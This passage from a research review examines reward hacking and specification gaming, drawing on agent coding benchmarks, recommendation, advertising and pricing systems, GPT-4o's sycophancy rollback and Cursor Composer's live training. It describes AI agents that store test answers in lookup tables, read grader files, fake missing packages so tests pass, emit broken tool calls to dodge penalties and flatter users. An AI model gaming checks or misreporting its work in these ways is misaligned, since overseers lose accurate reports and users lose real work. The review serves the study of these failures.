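where each *s* is the share of tests passed. A program that passes all the visible tests and 60 per cent of the held-out ones has a gap of 40 percentage points.

Agents passed nearly all the visible tests on projects of every size, but their scores on held-out tests varied widely. The 90th percentile of the gap between the two scores grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in code size (the paper's abstract gives 28). The largest gap was 21 points on projects under 10,000 lines and 100 points on projects over 25,000. However, code size accounts for only about a fifth of the variation (the fit has an R-squared of 0.21). Some small projects had features that interacted awkwardly, and some large ones divided neatly into independent parts.

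These figures are not simply a measure of cheating, though the benchmark does include an extreme case of it. One agent, asked to write a C compiler, compiled the visible test programs with an existing compiler and stored the results in a 2,900-line table. Its program then looked up the answers in the table, passing 97 per cent of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones.

But deliberate exploits like this were rare. Much more often, the parts of a program worked on their own but failed when combined. On the database project, agents tended to write separate code for each feature, with no shared record of which columns a query was using. One such program passed every visible test but only 35 per cent of the held-out ones, because the grouping code couldn't find columns that the joining code had created. Zhao and colleagues say that this is not deliberate reward hacking. It is also doubtful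 whether it counts as specification gaming at all, because the separate pieces do part of what was intended, and a programmer who lacked the skill to build the whole system would leave the same gap.

Two other results suggest that lack of ability accounts for much of the gap. First, weaker models had larger gaps than stronger ones, even though both did well on the visible tests. Second, adding combined-feature tests to the visible set did not consistently shrink the gap. On the database project it fell from 35 points to 9, as one would expect if the agents had lacked only a reason to make the parts fit, but it grew by 25 points on the C compiler and barely moved on several other projects. The database result should also be read with some caution, because that project has only 11 held-out tests, each worth nine points.

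A gap can also come from something nobody thought to test. Zhao and colleagues examined a C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written under human supervision. The compiler passed a well-known suite of over 900 test programs, and on SpecBench it scored 97.8 per cent on the visible tests and 83.3 per cent on the held-out ones. Nearly all of the difference came from invalid programs, which the compiler accepted instead of reporting an error. The suite its developers had used contained only valid programs. In this report's terms, the failure was unmeasured, and it had little to do with the project's length.

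Comparing a parser with a kernel can't isolate the effect of length, because they are different tasks. An earlier study by the same group, appended to the SpecBench paper, does this better by keeping the tasks the same and giving agents more steps. Agents tried to speed up pieces of GPU code. The visible score measured the speed of each piece in isolation, and the hidden score measured the speed of training a whole model with it. The gap between success on the visible and hidden scores grew from 26.4 per cent after 10 steps to 57.8 per cent after 100.

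More steps also meant more candidates to choose from, and the search procedure favoured those with the best visible scores. This is the selection pressure behind Goodhart's law. In the C compiler example, the agent had written a genuine compiler earlier in the same run that passed 53 per cent of the visible tests and 43 per cent of the held-out ones, but the search procedure selected the lookup table instead. The measure of hacking is also broad, since it includes code that really is faster but makes up too little of the whole to speed up training.

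*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) recorded exploits directly instead of inferring them from a gap. The benchmark logs what each agent does with its files and commands, and flags actions such as editing a test or inventing the results of a skipped step. Thaman varied the length of the work by chaining up to seven tasks, each of which needed the results of the one before. Exploits were uncommon in chains of one or two tasks, became somewhat more common up to four, jumped at five, and then levelled off.

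Another possible cause of the jump is that, in every family of tasks, the fifth step is the first that the grader checks against data hidden from the agent. From then on, agents can't check their own work, and Thaman thinks this is why the rate rises so sharply. If so, a short chain with a hidden check at the start should show the same effect, and length would matter less than it seems. Each model was also tested on only five chains of each length.

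Thaman also made harder versions of the tasks, with more data, tighter budgets and misleading extra files, but left the opportunities for exploits unchanged. The typical honest solution went from 12 tool calls to 23. None of the 13 models gamed less on the harder tasks, and the rate for OpenAI's o3 rose from 11.8 to 19.6 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from zero to 1.8 per cent and Claude Opus 4.5 from zero to 1.2 per cent. Neither of these increases is statistically significant, and a model that scored zero in the standard test could still have had a true rate of up to 1.3 per cent. But the pattern across all the models is unlikely to be chance.

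The harder tasks were also longer, so this comparison cannot separate the effect of difficulty from the effect of length. Roth and colleagues separated them in one game, Wordle, by allowing fewer guesses, which makes the game harder but shorter. They made two other puzzles harder by adding disks to move or by shuffling the tiles more. Cheating rose with difficulty across most of the models and games. This suggests that long tasks may encourage gaming largely because honest work on them is hard and often fails, but the evidence is weak because each setting had only ten runs.

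Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared how often models gamed at low and high levels of reasoning before acting. All six models gamed more often at the high level, but for three of them the difference was within the margin of error, and every model had at least one setting in which more reasoning reduced gaming. The two Claude models gamed as much or more with no reasoning at all. The effect is therefore weak, and a developer couldn't safely infer from it that a model will game more if it reasons for longer in deployment.

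### Tools and permissions

The clearest evidence about tools comes from removing them. In Thaman's standard set-up, the agent can read folders containing the grader's material, as it can in some widely used benchmarks. In one task, the agent has to extract certain identifiers from a 50-megabyte log, which takes about eight steps if done honestly. In one run, o3 listed the contents of a grader folder, found a file with the identifiers already extracted, and copied them in two steps. When that folder was removed, the same agent did the work properly.

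Thaman then applied several such measures together, including restricting file access, protecting the grader and checking each step. Across all models, the exploit rate fell from 6.5 to 0.8 per cent, while the task success rate stayed about the same, at 83.2 per cent before and 82.8 per cent after. Restricting file access alone cut exploits by 36.9 per cent, which was only part of the total reduction. A developer who tests an agent in a locked-down environment and then releases it into an open one might therefore see a lower exploit rate in testing than users will see after release.

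This comparison is closer to a carelessly designed test than to real work, where an answer key is rarely stored next to the question. Thaman also ran every task without network access, so the results don't show how agents behave when they can reach live internet services.

Roth and colleagues deliberately gave agents access to exploits. Their full benchmark covers 21 games and four planted exploits. On average, the 12 models tested used an exploit in 17.2 per cent of runs, each consisting of three games. Agents exploited a bug in the game's rules in 34.8 per cent of runs, read their opponent's instructions in 17.5 per cent, opened a file containing the answer in 12.7 per cent and tampered with their opponent's instructions in 3.8 per cent. Agents needed the filesystem to open an answer file, so a developer testing the games without it would have found none of those cases.

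Avoiding one exploit was a poor predictor of avoiding the others. GPT-5.4 never opened an answer file but exploited the planted bugs in 28 per cent of runs. Grok 4.1 Fast opened the answer file in 56.3 per cent of runs but never tampered with its opponent. Testing for the exploits that developers anticipate therefore gives them little assurance about exploits they haven't thought of.

The figures are hard to interpret as rates of cheating. The instructions told agents to follow the rules of the game but did not mention the surrounding files, and the software counted any opening of the answer file as an exploit, even though some agents may have just been looking around. A weak player could also trigger a bug by accident. Roth and colleagues reply that the models often acknowledge the rules in their written reasoning before breaking them, and that repeated exploits are hard to attribute to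 chance. When they explicitly forbade hacking, the exploit rate fell for every model but didn't reach zero.

Real use can also lack software packages that are available in tests. Agents that set up software usually practise on public projects, whose components anyone can download, but a company's own code may need a package from a private server that the agent cannot reach. Matter (2026), in *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents*, a project report from Uppsala University, built small projects with this problem. Their tests could pass only if the agent wrote a fake version of the missing package or changed the tests. An honest agent would report that the set-up had failed.

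Without special measures, both models in the main experiment, Qwen3.5-Plus and GPT-5.6 Luna, produced passing tests in all 16 of their runs. The agents configured everything correctly on a comparison project where set-up was possible. In an earlier round of runs, asking the agent to report whether the tests passed, instead of telling it to make them pass, made no difference. Matter then tried several remedies from earlier research, with these results.

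| What the agent received | Qwen3.5-Plus: faked runs out of 16 | GPT-5.6 Luna: faked runs out of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 16 | 16 |
| A tool for reporting problems | 16 | 16 |
| A general policy against reward hacking | 16 | 16 |
| The policy and the reporting tool | 16 | 5 |
| The same, with a rule against substitute packages | 2 | 0 |
| A direct instruction to stop if a package is unobtainable | 3 | 0 |
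| The direct instruction and the tool, with the run ending after a report | 0 | 0 |

Offering a way out had no effect on its own, and neither model used the reporting tool when it was provided alone. A rule that named the forbidden act, combined with an easy way to stop, helped most. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues likewise found that letting a model abandon an impossible task, or telling it not to exploit particular features of its environment, substantially reduced gaming but did not eliminate it.

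The best remedy did not transfer easily to other software. Matter added it to Repo2Run and SetupX, two existing project-setup systems, and ran both with Qwen3.5-Plus. When the agent had to report problems by writing a text command, Repo2Run still produced passing tests in 16 of 16 runs and SetupX in 7. When every action, including reporting, became a built-in tool call, SetupX fell to zero but Repo2Run fell only to 13. Repo2Run reached zero only after Matter also replaced its main prompt and removed a reminder, repeated at every step, to get the tests to pass. The same model with the same rule can therefore go from always gaming to never gaming depending on the software around it, and a model's test result may not hold once a customer connects it to different software.

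Matter used only two impossible projects in these later experiments, so even repeated runs provide little evidence about how agents would behave on others. The results may also depend on whether agents recognize a test. In the logged reasoning from one SetupX run, an agent justified creating a fake package by saying it was in a test environment. It may have meant only the place where a project's tests run. But if it suspected that the exercise was artificial, the experiment could overstate how often agents fake packages in real work. The usual worry is the opposite, that models behave better when they notice a test.

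### From cause to incidence

These comparisons are good evidence that features of real use can cause gaming. The evidence is strongest where researchers changed only one thing, such as a customer's mood or a therapy client's character. It is weaker for task length, which usually changed along with difficulty, the number of candidates or the agent's ability to check its own work.

These experiments do not establish how often the same thing happens outside the laboratory. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 19 studies of eight behaviours, including reward hacking, that might make AI systems hard to control. Three of the reviewers independently judged whether each study measured what it claimed to measure, whether it covered the whole of the behaviour, and whether its findings would hold in other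 settings. None of the 19 studies received a high rating on the last criterion, known as external validity.

Uuk and colleagues rated the evidence for reward hacking from two studies as "weakly plausible". One study gave reasoning models an opportunity to game their task. The other trained models on a series of increasingly exploitable tasks, after which the models rewrote their own reward function in less than 1 per cent of cases. The rating describes the quality of the evidence, not the probability of the behaviour. The reviewers consider it established that models can game in these ways, but uncertain whether they would do so under natural conditions.

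Their search for studies ended in August 2025 and included none of the experiments described here, but their questions about external validity apply to them too. They ask whether a study used a narrow set of tasks, whether its setting differed from real use, and whether the experimenters' own choices could have shaped the outcome. Matter's two projects are a narrow set, Roth and colleagues' filesystem is an artificial setting, and Williams and colleagues chose the 2 per cent figure themselves. Some of these limits would be hard to remove. Uuk and colleagues point out that responsible research on the most dangerous behaviours may never reach high external validity, and Williams and colleagues gave ethical concerns as one reason for not testing their chatbot on real people.

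The experiments estimate *r* in the formula, but not *f*. If Matter's 16 runs per model were independent, then 16 fakes out of 16 would put *r* above about 80 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. If *r* is close to 1 and one real set-up in 20 needs an unobtainable package, agents would fake a package in about 5 per cent of set-ups. If only one in 10,000 needs one, they would do so in about 0.01 per cent, and few companies would notice. Matter cites a study of a public research archive in which only 25 per cent of files written in the language R ran at the first attempt, so incomplete set-ups are common, but most of those files may have needed only a package that anyone can download.

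## Field studies of recommendation, advertising and pricing systems

Field studies examine systems in real use, so they already include as many people or situations as an exploit needs. Three of them study narrow optimisers: one ranks posts, one places advertisements and one sets petrol prices. These programs do not act strategically towards their testers, so they did not hide any problems that the tests missed.

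Outside researchers carried out all three studies. They could measure effects on real people, but they had to infer much of what happened inside the systems, and they don't report what the companies tested before release. The studies therefore show that an effect occurs in use, but not that pre-release tests missed it. They also give some idea of which tests could have found it.

### Ranking posts on Twitter

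In early 2023, Twitter (now X) ordered each user's main feed by predicted engagement. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster* (2026) describes the process from code that Twitter published that March. For each request, the system gathered about 1,500 candidate tweets, roughly half of them from accounts the user followed. A model predicted the probability *p* of each kind of engagement, such as a like, a retweet or a reply. The system then multiplied each probability by a fixed weight *w* and added the results:

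score = *w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + …

In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) examined how good a proxy engagement is for what people want to see. In February 2023, 806 users in the United States installed a browser extension that recorded the first ten tweets in their ranked feed without showing them the feed. The researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts each user followed. The users then answered questions about all the tweets in random order.

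*Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) describes a common criticism of such audits, that the algorithm may simply reflect preferences it has learned from its users. Comparing the ranked feed with a chronological one accounts for whom people follow, but people might still prefer the angrier posts from those accounts. Milli and colleagues therefore also asked people, for each tweet, whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

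Milli and colleagues found that tweets in Twitter's ranked feed expressed more anger than those in the chronological feed, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility towards a political out-group, by 0.24. (By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 a medium one.) Among political tweets, the difference in anger was 0.75. Users liked the ranked tweets slightly more overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but liked the political ones less, by 0.18. Twitter's own randomised tests had found that the ranked feed made people spend more time on the platform, so a company that looked only at time spent would have seen an improvement.

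The ranking model needed real users because it learned from their reactions, but finding the problem took only about twenty tweets per person and a questionnaire. Twitter could have given the same questionnaire to a panel before releasing a new version, and if it didn't, it hadn't measured the exploit before release.

The researchers also re-ranked each user's tweets by what the user said they wanted. This feed was less angry and less partisan, but mainly because it contained fewer tweets from the user's political opponents. Hostility towards those opponents stayed about the same. Stated preference is therefore also a flawed proxy, although the small pool of tweets may have exaggerated this flaw. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), the feeds that young adults put together themselves had about as much content from across the political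 spectrum as the engagement-maximising feed, and overlapped with it less than random feeds did.

Milli and colleagues observed the feeds at one point in time, so they could not see how the algorithm and its users change each other. *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) suggests one way this could happen. The researchers asked 715 American users in autumn 2024 about their basic values, such as tradition or caring for others, and compared the answers with the values expressed in posts. Posts from accounts that people followed fitted their values moderately well, with an average rank correlation of 0.30. The values that the algorithm promoted from among those posts had a correlation of −0.15 with users' own values. The correlation was −0.23 for Democrats and −0.04 for Republicans, and in a replication the Republican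 correlation was slightly positive.

Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies are responsible. People's likes and reposts matched their stated values, but their replies hardly did, perhaps because people often reply to argue. X gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like, so a 2 per cent chance of a reply could count as much as a 54 per cent chance of a like. People who argued with a post would then see more posts that they were likely to dispute.

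That would be a live feedback loop, but the researchers did not test it causally. Their data on individual behaviour include only 961 engagements with labelled posts, from 149 people. If replies made up 6.8 per cent of these, as they did of engagement in the study, the evidence comes from about 65 replies. According to *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster*, X has since changed the system. It updated its prediction model in January 2026 and lowered the reply weight from 13.5 to 5 in the weights it published in August.

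Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, have stronger evidence that the algorithm changes its users, because they assigned feeds at random. In 2023, they gave active American users (4,965, according to Nature Asia) either the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks. Switching from the chronological to the algorithmic feed increased people's engagement, moved their political opinions in a conservative direction, and led them to follow conservative activists. Switching the other way had little effect, which the researchers think is partly because people kept following the accounts they had found through the algorithm.

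A chronological feed can therefore still reflect the algorithm's influence, as Milli and colleagues warned. If it does, their comparison probably understates the algorithm's total effect. Turning the algorithm off also does not fully undo its effects on users.

### A job advertisement in 191 countries

In *Algorithmic Bias*, Lambrecht and Tucker (2019) studied an advertisement for careers in science, technology, engineering and mathematics that a small careers website ran on Facebook in 191 countries. The website set every campaign to reach both men and women over 18 and offered at most 20 cents per click. It later raised this limit to as much as 60 cents in 29 countries where too few people had seen the advertisement.

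When a user loads a page, the platform typically holds an auction among advertisers for the space. The winner depends on the bids and on how likely the user is to click. Lambrecht and Tucker treat the system as optimizing for the most response for the advertiser's money.

The advertisement appeared about 2.5 million times to men and 2.0 million times to women, a difference of 28 per cent. In the 35 to 44 age group, the difference was 45 per cent. Yet women clicked on it more often, in 0.167 per cent of views compared with 0.131 per cent for men.

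Lambrecht and Tucker did not randomize anything in this study, so they tried to rule out explanations. The click rates count against the idea that the system had learned that women weren't interested. The gap also did not differ significantly between countries with high and low female education, employment or legal equality, which counts against the idea that the system had absorbed local prejudice.

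The remaining explanation was price. Facebook recommended that advertisers bid about 5 cents more on average for women than for men, and the difference was largest between the ages of 25 and 44. Data from an online retailer suggested that this was because women who clicked on its advertisements were more likely than men to go on to buy.

Suppose it takes 25 cents to win a woman's click and 15 cents to win a man's. A careers website with a limit of 20 cents will reach the man and lose the woman to a shop that bids more, even without targeting men. This could also explain why the website in the study paid almost the same for both sexes, about 12 cents per click, since it would have lost the auctions in which women's clicks cost more.

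The argument is weakest on how many women there were to reach. Lambrecht and Tucker report that women are 59 per cent of Facebook's active users worldwide but hold only 44 per cent of its profiles, and women also received 44 per cent of the views. The match may be a coincidence, because the website paused each country's campaign once more than 5,000 people had seen the advertisement, so small countries counted for more than their share of users. Women's overall share of profiles also does not explain why the gap was widest between the ages of 25 and 54. Still, the match weakens the price explanation, and Lambrecht and Tucker themselves call their evidence for it suggestive.

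Small campaigns in the United States produced a gap in the same direction on three other platforms. On Google's display network, men accounted for 38,000 views and women for 26,817, even though women clicked more often. On Instagram, men accounted for six times as many views as women, but they also clicked more, so the gap may reflect interest as well as price.

Lambrecht and Tucker also asked 152 people in an online survey how likely they would be to click on the advertisement, and men and women gave almost the same answer. If other advertisers' bids caused the gap, a survey could not have revealed it, because a survey has no competing advertisers. Lambrecht and Tucker point out that publishing the algorithm's code would not have helped much either, since readers would have seen only a program designed to keep costs down.

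A small live trial would have been enough to reveal the gap in views between men and women. The Twitter campaign cost $100, and counting its views by sex showed the gap. Correcting it was harder. The researchers tried to run separate campaigns for men and women, which would have allowed a higher bid for women, but Facebook rejected the advertisement because its rules against employment discrimination stop advertisers from excluding either sex.

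These figures come from a manuscript of March 2018, so they describe the advertising markets of that time.

### Petrol stations in Germany

A shop's pricing software changes what its rivals charge and then learns from their responses, which is a case of performative prediction. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) simulated a market in which every seller used Q-learning. The programs consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price without communicating. If one cut its price, the others punished it with price cuts of their own, then gradually returned to high prices.

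In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) looked for a similar effect among German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. The stations must report every price change in real time, so both software and economists can follow the whole market. The economists studied margins, the difference between the retail and the wholesale price.

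The economists did not know which stations had bought the software, so they looked for sudden changes in behaviour. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Clark and Ershov, 2023), an article by two of them, explains the method. The economists tracked how often a station changed its price, how quickly it responded to its rivals, and how it responded to oil prices and to local weather. They counted a station as an adopter if the sharpest shifts in at least two of these four measures came within the same four weeks. About 20 per cent of stations qualified, and most of the shifts came in the summer of 2017.

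Stations that adopt may differ from those that don't, for instance in having better managers. The economists therefore used the share of a brand's stations that had adopted as a stand-in for a decision by the brand's headquarters. Headquarters can make adoption cheaper, but its decision should not depend on one station's circumstances. This method would still mislead if a brand changed its pricing strategy in other ways at the same time.

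By this method, adopting the software raised margins by about 15 per cent. The increase came only at stations with local competitors. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if every station adopted the software. They were then almost 40 per cent higher than in markets where no station did. Better demand forecasts should have helped stations without competitors too, so the pattern suggests that the software weakened competition.

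The average effect is less certain than the difference between markets. In a draft from January 2021, Assad and colleagues used three signs of adoption instead of four, counted about 30 per cent of stations as adopters and estimated an average increase of 9 per cent. Their estimate for two-station markets where both stations adopted was already 38 per cent.

The draft also reports that margins began to rise only about a year after all the stations in a market had adopted pricing programs. This fits with programs slowly learning that undercutting is unprofitable. After adoption, stations became more likely to respond to a rival's price cut by immediately cutting their own prices, but no more likely to follow a price rise.

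Other explanations remain possible, because the price records can show that margins rose but not what the software learned. The draft cites theoretical work in which competing algorithms raise prices without colluding. Stations might also have shared a supplier, since Harrington (2024) writes that many German stations adopted software from one company, a2i Systems. A program used by several competitors could coordinate them by pooling their data. Clark and Ershov note that outsiders can't directly observe which program each station runs.

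A station owner who tried the software against rivals without it would have seen no change in margins, however long the trial lasted, because the effect required rivals to adopt the software too. Calvano and colleagues showed that a simulation with several learning programs could produce the effect. Clark and Ershov suggest that regulators test pricing algorithms in simulated markets before deployment and flag any that punish price cuts to keep prices high.

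### Whether these effects are gaming

Whether these effects count as gaming depends on whose purpose they defeat, because in a market the system's owner, its users and the public may want different things.

The petrol case is better described as harm to outsiders than as specification gaming, because the software did what its owner wanted. Petrol stations buy pricing software to increase profit, and margins rose. Drivers paid for the increase, but the software had no instruction to serve them. Software that learns not to undercut its rivals could also obey the letter of competition law while defeating its purpose, which is to keep prices competitive. Authorities mostly look for communication between competitors, because collusion is hard to prove from prices alone, and Clark and Ershov write that adopting pricing software independently would not break the law in most jurisdictions. But nobody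 scores the software on obeying competition law, so the law is neither its objective nor its measure.

The advertiser intended its advertisement to reach people regardless of sex, but the advertising system optimised an objective that left this out. The system can be defended on similar grounds, since the advertiser asked for cheap clicks from adults, got them, and never specified a balance between men and women. But the same defence would also cover the robot arm that flipped its Lego block, which did what its reward specified.

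Whether the skew was an exploit depends on whether showing the advertisement to fewer women improved the system's score. If Lambrecht and Tucker are right about prices, it did, because men's clicks were easier to win within the limit. The skew was then a mild exploit from the website's point of view, since women still received 44 per cent of the views. If the skew only reflected who had a Facebook profile, it was not an exploit. Either way, the system worked as designed for Facebook, which sells its space by auction.

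Twitter's ranking is the strongest candidate for specification gaming, at least for political tweets. *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good* describes the goal of social media platforms as keeping users entertained to maximise use and exposure to advertising. A feed that made people stay longer would have met that goal. Epstein and colleagues describe a different aim for such ranking, which is to learn from engagement what users value. If that was Twitter's aim, the ranking exploited the engagement measure by showing people political tweets that they engaged with but didn't want to see.

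Ranking by engagement alone may fail a platform's own commercial purpose. Milli and colleagues cite a workshop of 18 experts from seven large platforms, who agreed that using survey answers in ranking can improve user retention. This would matter to the platform even if the users did want the angry tweets, despite what they told researchers. Economists often take that view, trusting what people do over what they say they want, partly because survey answers can predict behaviour poorly. Since users slightly preferred the ranked feed overall, engagement seems to be a tolerable proxy for what they want from tweets in general, but a poor one for political tweets.

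Who notices a problem depends partly on whom it harms. A company has good reason to investigate a fall in its own results, but a petrol station owner has little reason to investigate a rise in margins. Outside economists could study the German petrol market because stations there had to publish their prices. Assad and colleagues circulated a draft of their study in 2020, about three years after the pricing software became widely available.

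## Language models trained on the reactions of real users

Two developers of language models have described models that learned to game the reactions of real users. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in its chatbot ChatGPT, because the new version flattered people. In March 2026, Cursor, which makes a code editor, described how its coding model Composer had found two ways to avoid bad marks from programmers. Developers know what they rewarded and when they changed it, whereas the economists who studied German petrol stations had to infer which ones had bought pricing software. However, both companies were writing about their own products, and neither published its rewards in enough detail for outsiders to check the explanation.

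### Thumbs up as a reward

To update GPT-4o, OpenAI has the model write answers to a prompt, scores them with several reward signals, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The signals include correctness, safety and whether users like the answer, and their relative weights affect the finished model. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. The update also added newer data and changed how the model used its memory of earlier conversations.

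Each of these changes had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. A small calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose the primary signal scores a candid answer 2 points above a flattering one, and users' thumbs score the flattering answer 3 points above the candid one. If the thumbs carry a share *w* of the total weight and the primary signal carries the rest, flattery wins when

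3*w* > 2(1 − *w*),

which means when *w* is above 0.4. A developer might test two changes separately, each of which moves a quarter of the weight to what users like, and see candid answers win both times. With both changes in place *w* is 0.5, and the model learns to flatter.

OpenAI's account gives no weights, but Meta has published an experiment that varied them. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict which replies from the Meta AI chatbot would get a heart emoji from users. They combined this reward with rewards for helpfulness (weight 0.7) and safety (weight 0.3), and trained three chatbots that were identical except for the weight on predicted hearts, which was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. They then compared the chatbots in an A/B test, randomly assigning users to one of the three, with at least a million prompts for each.

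Hearts rose by 9.7 per cent at the lower weight and 28 per cent at the higher one, while the models' helpfulness scores fell by 4 and 16 per cent. The replies became more cheerful and more likely to end the conversation, because users often leave a heart as they sign off, and replies containing "bye" had been twice as likely as average to receive one. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72 per cent to 2.0 and then 2.8 per cent. At the highest weight, the chatbot sometimes said goodbye in every reply to a person whose messages were unclear.

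Only about 0.1 per cent of replies got a heart, so a 28 per cent increase means 28 more hearts per 100,000 replies. "Bye" appeared in about 2,100 more replies per 100,000, so the great majority of the extra farewells can't have earned a heart. The habit still spread because training rewarded predicted hearts, not real ones. The version that gamed most also got the most hearts in the A/B test, and Han and colleagues identified the problem by reading replies. They limited it by choosing a lower weight, and suggest rewarding predicted hearts only where the helpfulness score is already high.

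### What OpenAI's checks found

OpenAI began releasing the GPT-4o update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. It monitored early use over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday 28 April it started a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

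*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, adds detail on how the update passed the company's checks. Engineers had made many candidate versions and kept the handful that scored best for intelligence and safety. One of these, known internally as HH, stood out in the A/B tests. Together, the two accounts describe the following checks before release.

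| Check | What it covered | Result for the update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mainly harm by malicious users, and topics such as suicide | Among the best of the candidates |
| A/B tests | Thumbs, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use | Users preferred it and came back more often |
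| Hands-on trials by expert testers | How the model feels to use | Some testers found it slightly off |
| Evaluation for sycophancy | – | None in the release process |

The accounts disagree about what the testers noticed. OpenAI writes that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on trials, and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to validate the user and set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. If the employees they interviewed are right, one of the checks did reveal the exploit, and the company gave more weight to its metrics. OpenAI partly concedes this, saying it launched because users had responded well and that this was the wrong call.

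### An exploit that nobody measured

The flattery was mostly an exploit that OpenAI had not measured, and it could have appeared before deployment. When one user asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it had potential. A tester could have typed the same question in March. OpenAI's Model Spec, a public statement of how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy. The company was researching related problems such as emotional reliance but had not made that research part of its release process. Hill and Valentino-DeVries note that its competitor Anthropic had developed a sycophancy evaluation in 2022.

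Even a rough test would probably have caught HH's flattery, which was widespread enough for the complaints to start at once. Public sycophancy benchmarks often missed the harmful habits that models learned in the simulated therapy experiments, but those models misbehaved in particular settings, some of them only with a small group of users.

Other parts of the problem may have appeared only in real use. OpenAI has seen memory of past conversations make sycophancy worse in some cases, and a tester with a new account has no past conversations. The company also says that people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more often than they had a year earlier. That shift would make the same tendency to agree more harmful even if the model had not changed. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the rollback, says that the company had not fully accounted for how people's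 interactions with ChatGPT evolve over time, which would be hard to see in a brief trial.

The A/B tests were also limited because comparing HH with GG, a version from late March, could show only the flattery that HH had added. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic, and according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, GG was one of them. When OpenAI withdrew HH, it went back to GG rather than an earlier version because GG was better at mathematics, science and coding. OpenAI acted on HH after about three days, but a milder form of the same exploit had been in use for a month and stayed in use afterwards.

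### Composer's five-hour loop

Most coding models learn in simulated environments, copies of software projects where the model can run commands and is scored automatically. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues argue in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the person giving the instructions is the hardest part to simulate. Cursor therefore also trains its Composer model on interactions with real users.

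Each cycle starts with a checkpoint, a saved version of the model, that is already serving customers. Cursor collects billions of tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) from customers' sessions, converts their responses into rewards, and uses these to adjust the model's weights. It then runs the new checkpoint through its test suites and, if it finds no significant regression, releases it to customers. The cycle takes about five hours, so users are responding to almost exactly the model being trained. Jackson and colleagues say that older feedback would make it easier to push a behaviour past the point where it helps.

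In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Cursor's research lead Federico Cassano says that the rewards come from signs that a user was happy or sad with the model's output. He describes live training as a way to improve a model that is already good, because people won't use a bad one or give it feedback. Live training also produces weaker evidence from each task, because the model gets only one attempt at a real user's task, while in a simulation it can try the same task 16 or 128 times and learn from the differences.

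Jackson and colleagues report three gains from A/B tests of Composer 1.5. Edits by the model were 2.28 per cent more likely to remain in the user's code, users sent 3.13 per cent fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and delays fell by 10.3 per cent. These figures come from the company that makes the product, and the post includes no sample sizes or margins of error. A model could also game the measure of lasting edits by making only the edits it is sure of, so that a larger share survive even though it does less of the work.

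### Broken tool calls and needless questions

Composer did almost exactly that, and it also used a cruder method involving tool calls, the structured requests a model makes to read a file or run a command. Cursor originally threw out any training example that contained an invalid call. Composer began to emit broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid the penalty for failing.

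Suppose a model earns 1 point for success and loses 1 for failure, and has a chance *s* of completing a task. An honest attempt then earns 2*s* − 1 points on average, or −0.6 for a hard task with *s* = 0.2. A broken call removes the example from the data and so scores 0, which beats an honest attempt whenever *s* is below 0.5. Cursor fixed the reward by counting broken calls as failures. In this example, a broken call now loses 1 point, so an honest attempt is the better choice again.

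A model could learn from examples that its developer had thrown away, probably because training kept making failed honest attempts less likely, which necessarily made other responses more likely. Training never discouraged broken calls as a response to hard tasks. Jackson and colleagues write that Composer emitted them deliberately, but the exploit doesn't require a plan.

In the other exploit, Composer asked clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Part of the reward depended on the edits it made, so when it asked a question instead, there was no code to penalise. Cursor could not simply punish questions, because a good assistant asks when a request is ambiguous. With a well-designed reward, asking would at some point stop increasing the reward, but a quirk in this one meant that it never did. Cursor's staff noticed through monitoring that the share of responses containing edits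 had fallen steeply, and they changed the reward until editing was stable. The post does not give the new formula.

Unlike GPT-4o's flattery, these exploits arose from the live loop, so even a perfect test of Cursor's first release could not have found them. But Cursor also tested every new checkpoint. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes its main benchmark, CursorBench, which consists of tasks from Cursor engineers' own sessions. The requests are shorter and vaguer than those in public benchmarks, with a median of 390 characters against 1,185 or more, so they should give a model reason to ask questions. Cursor also separately evaluates how the model handles ambiguous prompts.

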